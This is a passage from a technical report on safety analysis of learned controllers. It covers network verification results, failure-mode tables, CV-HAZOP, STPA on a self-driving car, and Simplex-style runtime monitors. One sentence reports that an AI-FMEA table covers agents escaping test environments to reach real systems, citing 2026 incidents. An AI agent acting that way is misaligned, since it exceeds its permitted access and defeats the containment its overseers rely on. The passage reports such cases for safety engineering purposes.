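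The team also measured how far the inputs could change around five arbitrary points before the advice changed. At three of the points, no change of up to 0.1 in any input altered the advice, but at the other two a change of 0.05 was enough. Because the safe margin differs from point to point, this is another reason why testing a few inputs gives little evidence about nearby ones.

These results took about ten days of computing, not counting the questions the program failed to answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs have now answered all the questions in a slightly larger set of 186 about ACAS Xu. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Each question had a limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set takes at most six hours.

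This weakens the objection about retraining, at least for networks of this size. A proof no longer applies once the network's values change, but engineers can repeat it overnight. The competition's new file format can also express properties that involve more than one network, so an engineer could in principle use it to ask where a retrained network differs from its predecessor by more than a chosen margin.

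### What larger networks can be checked for

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million adjustable values, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. But the questions about large image networks are much narrower. Most are about whether small changes to one given image could change the network's answer. One set concerns robot cameras that move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best program settled 160 of 200 questions about medium-sized image classifiers within the time limit. A proof that the answer cannot change covers only small changes to the chosen image, not other images the network may receive.

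A feedwater controller has more in common with another set, which covers simple control tasks with two to six state variables. For every state within stated bounds, the program must show that the system respects its constraints and that, once inside a safe region, it stays there. To make this possible, the researchers built the behaviour of the controlled system into the network under test. Three programs settled all twelve cases, proving the properties in six and finding violations in the other six. A similar proof for a steam generator looks feasible if the controller is small, but it would apply only to a mathematical model of the steam generator.

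Researchers have also made it possible to prove properties of a camera-based system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They put an image-generating network in front of the controller, so that four numbers replace the camera image as input. Two give the aircraft's position and heading, and two represent changes in the surroundings. Nine programs settled all 60 questions about whether the output stayed close to a simpler formula. The answers cover only images that the generator can produce, so they exclude a wet taxiway with a reflected light if the generator cannot produce one.

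The ACAS Xu properties are also limited because they concern one piece of advice at a time. A network can satisfy many sensible rules about single outputs and still guide an aircraft into danger over a series of them. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) distinguish open-loop checks, which examine a network's output, from closed-loop checks, which follow a system under the network's control over time. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) bases the conclusion in its title on closed-loop analysis of the early networks.

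The checking programs also make mistakes. In 2026, eight of the thirteen entrants, including the overall winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the counterexample needed to support it. Rounding is a persistent problem because a proof may assume exact arithmetic, while the installed computer rounds every step. Ladner and colleagues say network verification is still an open problem. An engineer who relies on such a proof would be wise to obtain it from two independent programs.

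### A controller that learned the average

The next example is hypothetical. Suppose that the learned feedwater controller has been trained on records from a healthy plant, in which the three level channels agree except for small random errors. It has learned to keep their average at 50 per cent, which would be reasonable. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average of three readings has about 14 per cent less random error than the median. Tests on further records from the same plant would also favour the average.

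Channel 1 now sticks at 100 per cent. The controller reduces the feedwater until the average is back at 50. If L is the true level, which the other two channels still measure correctly,

(100 + L + L) / 3 = 50

so L = 25. A controller that followed the median would have kept the level at 50. The table gives the result for other stuck readings:

| Channel 1 sticks at | True level if the controller holds the average at 50 | True level if it holds the median at 50 |
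|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 35 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 | 50 |

Once the level has settled at 25, the feedwater flow again matches the steam flow. The valve command is steady, on time and within its normal range. The reactor does not trip, because the level is above 20. Only one of the six output rows, "plausible but wrong", describes this failure, and it does not show where to look.

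The margin above the trip limit has fallen from 30 points to 5. If an ordinary change in turbine load briefly lowers the level by 10 points, a plant at 50 per cent dips harmlessly to 40, but this one dips to 15 and needs a trip, which channel 1 cannot vote for. The learned controller has brought back the interaction that the median selector prevented, although nobody changed the protection system.

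An FMEA of the instruments would include a row for "channel 1 sticks at 100", but the analyst may miss the effect of that failure. If a median selector combines the readings, the analyst can work out the effect from the design. The learned controller has no written rule for combining them, and an analyst who assumes that it behaves like the old controller will write "no significant effect" in the effects column.

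Once the row exists, finding the true effect takes little work. The analyst has to connect the network to a simulation of the steam generator, make channel 1 stick, and wait for the level to settle. Just feeding the network readings of 100, 50 and 50 would show only that it starts to close the valve. The plant could put a median selector in front of the network so that the network never receives the bad reading.

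### Which uses of the table survive

The table is still a sound way to trace how a wrong command affects the plant and to decide what protection must be available. The analyst can do both without knowing the command's trigger or cause. The table is also still the right method for analysing the sensors, valves, power supplies and computers around the network.

Those hardware rows can also supply tests and properties to prove. For example, a simulation can test the requirement that the true level stays between 40 and 60 when one level channel sticks anywhere between 0 and 100, and a checking program might prove it for a small enough controller. The effects have to be established again after each retraining, because a new version could replace the median with the average while its ordinary test results improve.

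The failure-mode table cannot serve as a catalogue of what will make the network fail, or why, so a reviewer cannot treat a full set of rows as evidence that the important triggers have been found. Exhaustive checking can fill part of this gap for a small network with a few numerical inputs, one stated property at a time, but no method yet does so for a network that interprets camera images over a whole operating domain.

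## What do the adapted analysis methods find in systems with learned components?

An analyst can list every kind of wrong command a neural network could send to a valve, but not the situations in which it will send one. Safety engineers have therefore adapted their methods to start from things they can list: the steps of the training process, the objects and lighting in front of a camera, and the commands a controller can give. These starting points lead to different hazards, and the evidence that the methods find them is uneven.

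### Failure modes of the training process

Manufacturers use process FMEA, in which each row describes a step in making a product instead of one of its parts. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply it to machine learning in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. All but one of them work for Torc Robotics, which develops automated vehicles. They divide the work into eleven steps, from requesting and collecting data, through training and tuning, to deploying the network and studying how it performs in use. At each step, the team uses guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to think of failures, then records the causes of each failure and the practices that might prevent it.

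The team also rates each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ratings to get a *risk priority number*. Here is a row for the feedwater controller that learned to hold the average of three level channels, with invented ratings from 1 to 10:

| Step | Failure | Cause | Effect | Risk priority number | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | No records of a stuck level channel | Engineers recorded only a healthy plant | Water level falls when one channel sticks high | 8 × 5 × 9 = 360 | Add simulated sensor failures to the training and test data |

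If the action lowers the likelihood and detection ratings to 2 each, the number falls to 32. The row identifies the training data as the source of the defect, and developers can correct it there. But the published template describes the data only as possibly "incomplete or insufficient" and recommends collecting a wide variety of scenarios, including rare events, so someone who knows the plant still has to think of including a stuck sensor.

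A team that works through failures in order of priority number could deal with a nuisance before a rare fatal accident. A failure rated 10 for severity and 2 on each of the other two scales gets a priority number of 40, while one rated 4 on all three gets 64. The ratings also compress large differences. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the likelihood scale runs from below 0.01 per cent to above 5 per cent, at least a 500-fold range.

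Some of the template's remedies do not address the failures they are listed for. For a badly chosen algorithm, Schmitt and colleagues suggest automatic tuning, which adjusts the chosen algorithm but may leave the wrong one in place. They also list the danger that integration can hide a network's failures or introduce new ones. Their remedy is a performance threshold that the network must meet before deployment, but a network could meet it and still interact badly with a safety monitor.

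The original eleven steps had no separate step for labelling, in which people mark the correct answer for each training example, although the paper mentions cleaning up labels during preprocessing. In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) add a step for constructing these answers and a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. They also apply the method to automated vehicles and humanoid robots, after the first version left a demonstration to future work, and now call it proven. The added steps suggest that using the method exposed gaps in it, which is a good reason to treat the template as a starting point.

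*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives a more general AI-FMEA table, which lists twelve failure modes with typical causes, signs that would reveal each one, and controls. For example, a car's detector may get worse after the carmaker fits a new camera, because the images no longer resemble the training data. The suggested signs include more errors on a fixed set of test cases, and the controls include re-evaluating the affected functions.

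Most of the twelve modes concern AI agents (programs that plan and act through other software), and only a few apply to a controller in a car or power station. The table also has no column for effects, the part that took the most analysis in the boiler and steam-generator examples. An analyst would have to add one to learn whether a worse detector makes the car brake late or merely brake too often. The paper's three case studies illustrate statistical models of failure data, so they do not test whether the table helps analysts find hazards.

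One of the twelve rows in the table by Pan and colleagues covers agents that escape from a test environment and reach real systems, and they cite several such incidents from 2026. As with a catalogue of valve failures, a new team can use the table to learn about failures it may not have experienced, but the table is less useful for anticipating failures nobody has yet seen.

### Guide words for what a camera may encounter

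Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. An analyst combines a quantity, such as the gas flow to a boiler, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and asks what each combination would mean. For example, "no gas flow" leaves the house cold, and "more gas flow" may overheat the boiler.

In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They followed the light from its source to the program that interprets the image, and divided this path into seven locations, including light sources, the medium, such as air, objects, and the camera's optics and electronics. They described the locations with 52 parameters, such as transparency and texture. They also added ten guide words for space and time, such as "close" and "faster", to the seven standard ones.

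The 52 parameters and 17 guide words give 884 combinations. Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings, and the result was a list of 947 entries. Nine experts worked on it over a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. These rows, slightly simplified, come from the list:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is brighter than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
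| Object, texture | No | The surface looks uniform | The program cannot match points between two images |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The program treats a mirrored scene as real |
| Objects, positions | Spatially periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The program confuses one object with another |

The list can show what a set of test images lacks. Zendel and colleagues tried this for stereo vision, in which a program estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant and looked for each one in three widely used collections:

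| Collection | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI had more than seven times as many image pairs as either indoor collection, but it covered only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. All three lacked many effects of multiple light sources, of the air between camera and object, and of the camera sensor. A program could do well on these collections without being tested on the missing effects.

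The researchers also tested whether the hazards made images harder to interpret. They outlined the affected areas and measured the errors six stereo programs made in them. For every program and image collection, the error rate was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in these areas as in the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of similar size had about the same error rate as whole images, so the size of the areas did not explain the difference. The KITTI results are less reliable because the laser that supplied the true distances had readings for less than half of the pixels, and reflections and dark surfaces affected those readings.

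This is good evidence that the listed hazards are difficult, but it does not show what share of the difficult images contain one. An engineer would need to know that share before treating the list as complete. The six programs also used conventional matching methods, but Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) included a neural network in a later comparison, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, and again found that images with listed hazards tended to be harder.

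The later study also shows how much the analysts' judgement affects the count. For a very similar stereo task, its team reduced the generic list to 117 specific entries, whereas the earlier experts had kept 289. The team merged duplicates and rewrote vague entries because, it said, different analysts could read the same entry very differently. The image collections contained usable examples of 48 of the 117 entries, and another 50 did not appear in any of them. The missing situations included a cracked lens, mud on one camera, and fine particles such as pollen obscuring the whole scene.

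Most image collections contain too few examples to measure each hazard separately. In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues describe the group's own collection of driving images, which combines the hazards into ten clusters, such as blur, underexposure and windscreen effects. Blur may come from movement or poor focus, and the image often does not show which. Each image is rated none, low or high for each cluster, so a developer can see how much a network's performance falls as, say, glare gets worse.

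*WildDash* also tests images outside the network's intended use. Its benchmark has 141 ordinary test images and 15 that a driving system should reject, including an upside-down road, an aquarium and plain sensor noise. The 15 images help show whether a network flags input it cannot interpret or labels unrelated objects as traffic.

*Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) reports that the checklist has since grown to over 1,000 entries. It is a strong source of test cases because people can deliberately photograph or simulate the conditions it describes. However, these are conditions that people recognize as difficult, and a network may also fail on an ordinary-looking image. The checklist also does not cover what a car does with a wrong answer from the vision program.

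### STPA on a car with an emergency-braking monitor

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the harm to prevent and the commands that could cause it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes its four steps. The example here applies them to an imaginary self-driving car that travels at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h).

A learned controller uses camera images to steer, accelerate and brake a car. A separate monitor uses radar to measure the distance to the object ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If the car would reach the object within 1.5 seconds at the current closing speed, the monitor brakes at 8 m/s², the most the tyres allow. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. When the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary pedestrian, the monitor acts at a distance of 30 metres. The car travels 4 metres before the brakes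 respond and 25 metres while braking, so it stops 1 metre from the pedestrian.

**In step 1, the analyst defines the losses and hazards.** The loss is an injury to anyone on the road. Two hazards can lead to it. The car may be too close to someone to avoid a collision, or it may slow too suddenly for the driver behind to avoid one. The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "the car must always be able to stop before reaching anything in its path".

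**Step 2: draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what can give each command, and on what information:

```
Test results  →  developers          →  install a new network     →  learned controller
Camera        →  learned controller  →  steer, accelerate, brake  →  car
Radar         →  monitor             →  emergency braking         →  car
```

STPA treats people as controllers too, so the developers appear in the diagram. The learned controller and the monitor both command the brakes, but no line connects them.

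**Step 3: identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard if it were absent, incorrect, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short:

| Problem | Learned controller: ordinary braking | Monitor: emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Does not brake for a pedestrian | Does not brake for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead |
| Incorrect | Brakes too gently behind a slowing van | Brakes fully while the car is swerving |
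| Badly timed | Brakes in a bend instead of before it | Brakes only when the pedestrian is 20 metres away |
| Out of order | Releases the brake on a hill before the motor takes the load | Brakes before cutting off the accelerator |
| Too long | Keeps braking on a clear road with a car close behind | Holds the car on a level crossing |
| Too short | Releases the brake before the van has finished slowing | Releases the brake with the pedestrian still in front |

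The monitor can cause as many kinds of hazard as the controller. An FMEA of the learned network alone would miss the hazards in the right-hand column.

STPA also treats retraining as an action with its own hazards. Developers might install a retrained network too early, before testing it with the monitor, or too late, after a known defect has caused an accident.

**Step 4: identify loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why each unsafe action might occur. In one scenario for the last entry in the monitor's column, the car brakes for a pedestrian, but at a distance of 2 metres she is below the radar beam. The monitor's program treats the missing echo as a clear road and releases the brake. The camera network never detected her, so the learned controller accelerates to regain its target speed, and the car hits her.

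The radar, brakes and computers all worked as designed. The analyst could add a rule that the car must stay stationary after emergency braking until a person releases it. This rule is another control action, so the analyst must repeat the analysis for it. The "too long" row shows that holding the car for too long could leave it on a level crossing.

### When the controller and monitor disagree

The learned controller and the monitor use different sensors so that one is less likely to repeat the other's mistake. The same separation allows them to act on conflicting estimates of what is ahead:

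| Controller's estimate | Monitor's estimate | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Pedestrian ahead | Controller accelerates while the monitor brakes |
| Pedestrian ahead, with room to pass | Pedestrian ahead | Monitor brakes fully during the controller's swerve |
| Pedestrian ahead | Clear road | If the pedestrian does not exist, the monitor cannot prevent the unnecessary braking |
| Clear road | Clear road | If both estimates are wrong, nothing brakes |

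The second case is dangerous even though both systems have detected the pedestrian. Suppose the swerve needs a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². The tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total, so the grip left for braking is

√(8² − 5²) ≈ 6.2 m/s²

Braking or steering alone might have been safe, but if the monitor brakes at the full 8 m/s² while the car is steering, the tyres have no grip left to steer with, and the car may slide diagonally into the oncoming lane. Anti-lock brakes could preserve the steering by braking less hard, but at 6.2 m/s² the car would need about 36 metres to stop instead of 29.

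The designers could send the controller's planned path to the monitor, which would brake only if the path was blocked. But the monitor would depend on data from the component it is supposed to check. If the camera network had wrongly classified the space beside the pedestrian as empty, the monitor could accept a path that leads into a wall.

The controller can also create a demand that the monitor detects too late. Suppose it keeps the car 6 metres behind a van, with both travelling at 20 m/s. The gap is not closing, so the predicted time to collision is infinite and the monitor does nothing. The van then brakes at 8 m/s², and the camera network misses it. After 0.44 seconds, the predicted time falls to the monitor's threshold of 1.5 seconds, and the monitor's brakes respond 0.2 seconds later. By then the car is 4.4 metres from the van and closing at about 5 m/s, and it hits the van less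 than a second later. The designers had calculated the threshold for a stationary pedestrian. They could make the monitor check the following distance as well.

### Drafting the analysis with a language model

STPA takes a lot of expert time. Hong and colleagues propose having a language model draft much of the analysis while people make the important decisions. They tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, which is much less dangerous than a car.

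Their analysis covered 20 stakeholder groups for the chatbot, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged them into 50 hazards with human supervision. The team found some hazards it would not otherwise have expected, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

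The drafts also helped with the later steps. The team had planned a dashboard to monitor the chatbot, but the analysis showed that nothing ensured anyone would check it regularly. Uber's reliance on the operator in Tempe had a similar weakness.

A long list of hazards can still have many missing, and sorting it takes judgement. One of the 50 hazards was that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which describes a missing remedy rather than a dangerous condition. The team designed controls for only three of the 50. A language model can lengthen such lists with very little effort, but the analysis of a car would then be limited by the availability of engineers who can tell which entries matter and notice when merging two of them has lost a distinction.

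### Adding fault trees and redundancy

STPA does not calculate how likely an accident is. It can also hide redundancy, because an analyst may draw four identical protection channels as one controller. The diagram would then not show that a single software fault could disable all four.

HAZCADS and RESHA combine STPA with fault trees to analyze digital equipment in nuclear plants. *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes RESHA, short for "redundancy-guided system-theoretic hazard analysis". RESHA uses the layout of the redundant channels to guide the search for unsafe actions. It produces a fault tree that includes software, a list of single points of failure with their causes, and plans for defending against them.

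The team then estimated probabilities for the tree. In its model of a pressurized water reactor, a four-channel digital trip system reduced the probability of a failure to trip from 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. About 95 per cent of the remaining probability came from multiple control rods jointly failing to drop, so better software would hardly have changed the total.

This conclusion depends on the estimates for software, which Bao and colleagues make in two ways. When test data are scarce, they assume that software failures come from human errors during development. When data are plentiful, they use the defects found in testing. The first approach does not fit a learned component well, because the component can misread an image even when no developer made an identifiable mistake. The second would need new test data after each retraining. The fault tree's structure would still be useful for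 a learned component, particularly for finding two networks that share training data and may therefore make the same mistakes.

### Comparing the methods on one system

Few studies allow a direct comparison of FMEA and STPA. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) reports both analyses for software that generates images from text. The researchers considered three scopes along the development process and warn that results can differ drastically between them. One person led both analyses, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes the two methods as complementary.

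The Tempe crash offers another comparison, although only with hindsight. A careful analyst might have found different parts of the problem with each method:

| Method | What it could have found | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA of the development process | The problem definition leaves out people crossing away from a crosswalk | The one-second suppression of braking |
| CV-HAZOP | A bicycle partly hides the person pushing it, at night | Any decision made after the vision software, such as switching off Volvo's braking |
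| STPA | Braking comes too late, one braking system is off, and the operator does not take over | The lost tracking history, unless the analyst studied the tracking software |

STPA covers the most important interactions here because its diagram includes both braking systems and the operator. But it can miss interactions that involve parts the diagram omits. At Browns Ferry, a diagram of commands and measurements could have shown two separate pump controllers and left out the network that connected them. An FMEA of the network equipment would have been more likely to lead analysts to consider heavy network traffic.

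Analysts can also draw on one method when applying another. For example, an STPA analyst asking why the camera network might miss a pedestrian can find possible causes such as glare or a dirty lens in the CV-HAZOP checklist, and missing data or wrong labels in the FMEA of the training process.

### Whether STPA escapes the enumeration problem

The first three steps of STPA avoid much of the difficulty. The imaginary car has five commands, including the installation of a new network, and the analyst asks six questions about each, for a total of 30. Retraining does not add a command, so this part of the analysis stays valid. But "incorrect steering" is as broad as "wrong output" in a failure-mode table, and the analyst still has to think of the circumstances in which a command would be dangerous.

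The fourth step of STPA also has the enumeration problem, because the method offers no way to complete the list of reasons a network might miss a pedestrian. A claim to have found all the loss scenarios for a learned component is therefore as unsupported as a claim to have listed all its failure modes.

STPA makes the missing entries less important in some cases. The car must be able to stop whatever caused the controller to miss the pedestrian, and a monitor can enforce that constraint without a list of the causes. The analyst must then examine why the monitor might fail. Engineers may be able to work through most of the reasons if the monitor is a radar with a simple braking rule. But a monitor that needs a neural network to distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow has loss scenarios as open-ended as the controller's.

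## Can a monitor contain a component whose failures are unknown?

Engineers would not need a list of the learned controller's failures if they could prove that the emergency-braking monitor always stops the car in time. Reactor analysts likewise do not need such a list for a feedwater controller when they assume it fails in the worst possible way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, describes the aim as limiting a learned controller's authority instead of verifying the controller.

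### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier, so it was not invented for neural networks. It has four parts:

1. An untrusted controller runs the system in normal operation. It can be a neural network.
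2. A safe region contains the states from which the system can still avoid an accident.
3. A switching rule checks, at short intervals, whether the untrusted controller's next command would leave the system inside the safe region.
4. A verified backup controller takes over if the command would not.

The safe region excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure can no longer be avoided. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a wall five metres away has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time, so it is outside the region.

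If the system starts inside the safe region, it never leaves, no matter how the untrusted controller produces its commands. At each check, the rule lets the untrusted command through only if it would keep the system inside the region. Otherwise, the backup takes over and keeps the system there.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind a proof of this type. The check must never pass an unsafe command. Every state inside the region must have a safe action that leads to another state in the region. The system must also start in the region and stay within the conditions for which engineers verified the monitor. A check that sometimes rejects safe commands does not invalidate the proof, but it causes spurious actions.

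In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets control return to the neural network and retrains the network during operation. Its case studies included an artificial pancreas and a rover crossing a field of obstacles.

Engineers disagree about how thoroughly they must verify the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires rigorous verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. Others accept an unverified backup if the computer checks each planned escape path during operation and always keeps the latest safe one in reserve. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, used such checks with neural networks that controlled groups of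 simulated F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. With this approach, engineers must verify the check instead of the backup, and the check has to predict accurately where each aircraft will go.

### Run-time assurance for a taxiing aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires evidence that a program meets its requirements and does nothing unintended. In a Collins Aerospace presentation, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) points out that engineers cannot trace anything in a neural network's source code to a requirement. He proposes accepting that the network may behave unexpectedly and building an architecture that keeps such behavior from affecting safety.

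Cofer's team demonstrated this on a system that uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centreline, as in the earlier example. It used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy website. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. One added up velocity measurements from GPS, one found the painted line with conventional image processing, and one added up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and another program commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt.

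The inertial monitor shows why a conventional monitor also needs analysis. If its acceleration reading is wrong by a constant 0.01 m/s², its position estimate will be wrong by

½ × 0.01 × 30² = 4.5 metres

after 30 seconds, which is close to the five-metre limit in the earlier example. The system therefore used this monitor only when the other two were unavailable, starting from their best estimate.

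The order to slow down reduces needless halts on the runway, because a slower aircraft needs less distance to stop and the network and the monitors have more time to improve their estimates.

The team deliberately trained networks badly to imitate unexpected behaviour. One network learned only from morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, while another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both demonstrations. Cofer reports no success rates, so the work shows that such an architecture can contain a bad network, but not how often it would. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a later paper by Cofer and Schumann, combines a monitor with statistical analysis of a similar network to help meet European guidelines for learned components in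 aircraft.

### A switching rule for a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes take half a second to respond. If v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a

| Deceleration | Distance before the brakes respond | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² (good grip) | 6.9 m | 16.1 m | 23.0 m |
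| 3 m/s² (slippery road) | 6.9 m | 32.2 m | 39.1 m |

The monitor applies the brakes fully when the distance to the obstacle falls to d. This rule needs no information about the learned controller, but it does need a value for the deceleration.

If the designers choose 6 m/s² and the road allows only 3, the monitor acts at 23 metres and the car hits the obstacle at

√(13.9² − 2 × 3 × 16.1) ≈ 9.8 m/s

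or about 35 km/h. The monitor has followed its rule exactly, but the proof does not apply because the assumption about the road was false. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives the same warning about verified controllers in general: they can behave unsafely if the model used to verify them was inaccurate.

Choosing 3 m/s² would be safe on both roads but would interfere with ordinary driving. For example, suppose the learned controller approaches a queue of stationary cars and starts braking 26 metres away, at a comfortable 4 m/s², to stop 2 metres short. A monitor set for 6 m/s² never intervenes, because the distance left always exceeds the distance needed by at least half a metre. A monitor set for 3 m/s² brakes fully at 39 metres, before the controller has started to slow down. On a dry road, the car then stops 16 metres short of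 the queue, which the driver behind may not expect.

The designers could measure the grip and adjust the rule, but the guarantee would then depend on that measurement. They must also allow for the time between checks. The laser scanner (lidar) in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues took two measurements a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 6.9 metres between measurements, so a monitor using that scanner would have to act at about 30 metres even on a road with good grip.

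### Conditions for the guarantee

**Independent sensing.** The monitor must detect the obstacle without relying on the component it checks. Bansal and colleagues use a conventional lidar program that is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres, the program would detect a one-metre obstacle at up to 40 metres, but a half-metre obstacle only at up to 15 metres. For a car with the half-second delay and 6 m/s² of braking, the highest safe speeds would be about 69 and 39 km/h. The guarantee therefore comes with a speed limit, which depends on the smallest obstacle that the car must not hit.

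The monitor's command has to reach the brakes and take priority over the controller's. Volvo's emergency braking could not have met this condition in Uber's test cars because the brake module had no way to choose between commands from two systems.

**A reachable safe state.** A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its backup has to keep flying.

A monitor needs enough time to act. If a pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles ten metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, no braking rule can prevent a collision. The monitor could guarantee safety only by having already limited the car to 30 km/h beside those vehicles. Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all obstacles are stationary. Their guarantee also covers obstacles that are moving away, but it would not have covered the pedestrian crossing the road in Tempe.

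**Tolerable spurious actions.** Bansal and colleagues simulated a car driven by a neural network and made the network miss an obstacle by replaying commands it had given on an empty road. They ran each case ten times:

| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed past an obstacle in a nearby lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With a lidar monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
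| With a lidar monitor that also uses the network's lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lidar monitor prevented every collision but also stopped the car for an obstacle outside its path, because the monitor had no information about lanes. With the network's lane estimates, it usually only released the accelerator. In a separate simulation, the monitor sent the obstacle's position to the route-planning software, which then found a safe way to continue in 29 of 39 runs. These are small tests in clear daylight with no other traffic, but they show how much a monitor can disrupt ordinary driving even when its guarantee holds.

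### Letting the monitor use a learned output

Bansal and colleagues argue that using the network's lane estimates does not break the rule about independent sensing, as long as the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not feed into each other. Their guarantee covers only errors in obstacle detection. They treat correct lane detection as a background assumption, like working brakes, because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway.

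If both detectors are wrong, however, the monitor may treat an obstacle straight ahead as being in the next lane. Suppose that a lane error has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident by itself, an uncorrected obstacle error has a 50 per cent chance, and a lane error has a 20 per cent chance of misleading the monitor. When both errors occur together, the formulas in the paper give these accident probabilities:

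- 55 per cent with no monitor
- 10 per cent with the lidar monitor
- 19 per cent with the monitor that uses lane estimates

The lane estimates thus nearly double the risk in this case but reduce needless stops. How often the case arises depends on whether the two errors tend to occur together. In this car, both detectors used the same camera and lidar data, so glare or a dirty lens could affect both.

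Some hazards have no suitable conventional measurement. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but slow only slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser measures the distance to both but cannot distinguish between them. A camera can supply the missing information, but only after a learned component has interpreted the image. The monitor then has to evaluate that component's output.

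The backup controller has the same difficulty, because it is hard to design one that can drive through a city without learned perception. Many designs therefore hand control to a person or brake hard. Ferreira and colleagues note that a handover can be dangerous when someone must react fast, and that an emergency stop can be dangerous on a highway. Cofer had already asked in 2020 whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network.

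### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

The braking rule works because a formula describes the car's safe region. Nobody has such a formula for a robot arm that a neural network controls using camera images, so researchers try to learn the region from data. The result is a *barrier function*, which gives each state of the system a score B. It is a valid safety certificate if it meets three conditions:

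- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- On average, B does not rise from one step to the next while the system is in a safe state.

If B is 0.02 at the start, the system has at most a 2 per cent chance of ever becoming unsafe, because the average value of B cannot rise above 0.02 and B reaches at least 1 in every run that becomes unsafe.

A learned barrier function may break the third condition in situations missing from its training data, or when the surroundings change. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, built a monitor that tests this condition while the system is running. The method resembles a series of bets that the score will rise. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

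1 + λδ

where δ is the change in B and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before measuring the change. If the certificate is valid, these bets do not make money on average, and the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm at 20 therefore limits false alarms to 5 per cent of runs.

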